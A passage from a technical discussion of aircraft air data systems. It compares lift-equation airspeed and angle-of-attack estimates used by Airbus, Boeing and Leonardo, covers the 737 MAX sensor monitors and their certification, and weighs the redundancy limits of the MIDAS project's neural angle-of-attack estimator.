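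A test programme could achieve the figures in the last two rows, especially if engineers can simulate some of the failures realistically. These figures therefore support using a learned sensor alongside independent sources, provided that the sources really are independent.

### Equations already in use on aircraft

Several manufacturers calculate airspeed or check angle of attack without a learned model. The usual starting point is that lift equals the aircraft's weight $W$ multiplied by its load factor $n$, which is 1 in steady level flight. Solving for speed gives

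$$V = \sqrt{\frac{2nW}{\rho S\,C_L(\alpha)}} ,$$

where $C_L(\alpha)$ is the lift coefficient at angle of attack $\alpha$. According to Airbus' *Safety beyond standard* (2023), its Digital Back-Up Speed uses the angle-of-attack sensors, weight and load factor. Airbus also uses this estimate to make the autopilot less vulnerable to air data failures. Previously, losing two of the aircraft's air data sources disconnected it. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) adds that the engines can supply another airspeed reading if every pitot tube is wrong.

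A one-degree error in angle of attack causes a smaller percentage error in calculated airspeed at low speed. If the lift coefficient rises by 0.085 per degree, reading the angle one degree too high makes the calculated speed 7.5% too low at a lift coefficient of 0.5, but only 3.4% too low at 1.2, nearer the stall. Both errors exceed the 3% limit for a primary instrument, though they may be acceptable in an emergency.

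An airspeed estimate calculated from equations can still fail from the same cause as the sensors it replaces. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* warns that if ice affects two angle-of-attack sensors at once, the back-up speed scale on some A320-family aircraft could be wrong. The same icing could disable the pitot probes and corrupt the back-up speed. The directive requires new emergency procedures in the flight manual.

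Boeing's 787 calculates a synthetic airspeed from angle of attack and lift, but Boeing did not include this feature on the 737 MAX. According to AVweb's *Boeing Faulted, Not the Pilots*, a congressional committee found that a Boeing engineer had raised concerns about its absence. Comparing the calculated speed with the pitot speed might have exposed a faulty angle-of-attack vane, because the two speeds would have disagreed.

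After the two MAX accidents, Congress required a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" on the aircraft. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* described it as a third source of angle-of-attack data, but Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five monitors that check the two existing vanes. At take-off, for example, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle as the nose rises. If it does not, the software blocks its reading or substitutes a default value, and alerts the pilots to the failed vane. Pilots can also switch off a false stall warning.

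Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records for failed angle-of-attack sensors and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of failures, which Boeing does not give. Even if there were 300, the monitors could still miss up to 1% of similar failures. The engineers may also have designed the monitors around some of the same failures.

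*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified the aircraft with this system on 20 October 2026. Newly built MAX aircraft must have it from October 2027, and those already in service by October 2029. The approval is a precedent for checking sensors against expected behaviour, including behaviour during a transient, but not for a calculated or learned angle of attack.

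The Leonardo trainer does calculate an angle. Its estimate is

$$\alpha_{\text{est}} = \frac{m n_z g - q_c S C_{L0}}{q_c S C_{L\alpha}} ,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $n_z$ the vertical load factor, $q_c$ the pressure difference from the pitot-static probes, $C_{L0}$ the lift coefficient at zero angle and $C_{L\alpha}$ the slope of the lift curve. The software compares this with the probe's reading and never shows it to the pilot. If the two disagree, the aircraft stops using angle of attack to correct its static pressure and falls back on a simpler correction. A false alarm therefore costs some accuracy but does not leave the pilot without airspeed.

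In flight tests in spring 2023, the estimate agreed well with a reference boom on the nose in steady flight and in aerobatic manoeuvres. It does not work with the flaps out, because they change the lift curve and the flap-position signal does not meet the required assurance level. It also depends on pitot pressure. With a true lift coefficient of 0.5, a $C_{L0}$ of 0.1 and a lift-curve slope of 0.085 per degree, the estimate is 4.7°, but it rises to 10.6° if a blocked probe halves the measured pressure. An engineer can work out both limitations from the formula before the aircraft flies, which is the best argument for preferring equations in critical functions.

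### MIDAS

The European MIDAS project tried to make a neural estimator ready for a manufacturer to certify. Its unit combines pitot-static and temperature probes with a network that estimates angle of attack and sideslip. Brandl and Battipede expected that in 2021 the unit would become "a rare case of certifiable probe" with synthetic estimators, and Lerro gave the same date.

*Modular and Integrated Digital Probe for SAT Aircraft Air Data System*, the CORDIS report on the project's last period, which ended in April 2022, describes tested prototypes and a "preliminary qualification for civil applications", which is a step short of certification. The electronics could meet level B, with level A left for later, but this rating applies to the hardware and does not show that the network's angle estimates are correct. The report leaves the synthetic sensors' role open, since they could work alongside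 conventional sensors or replace them.

Lerro's calculation shows that a single unit cannot be the only source of angle of attack. Probe heaters fail about once in 10,000 hours, and a single unit would lose its angle of attack without warning more often than that. This is at least 100,000 times the limit of once in a billion hours. Lerro recommends three units. If they failed independently, all three would fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. But if 1% of failures affected all three at once, the rate would be once in a million hours, 1,000 times the limit.

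Three copies of the same network share every gap in their training data, so their errors are not independent in the way that heater failures can be. If all three were trained only on data from still air, as Brandl and Battipede's network was, they could give the same wrong angle of attack in a vertical wind, and a vote between them would accept it. An estimate from the lift equation would probably differ, because it does not use the aircraft's vertical speed over the ground, but it would still need a working pitot probe.
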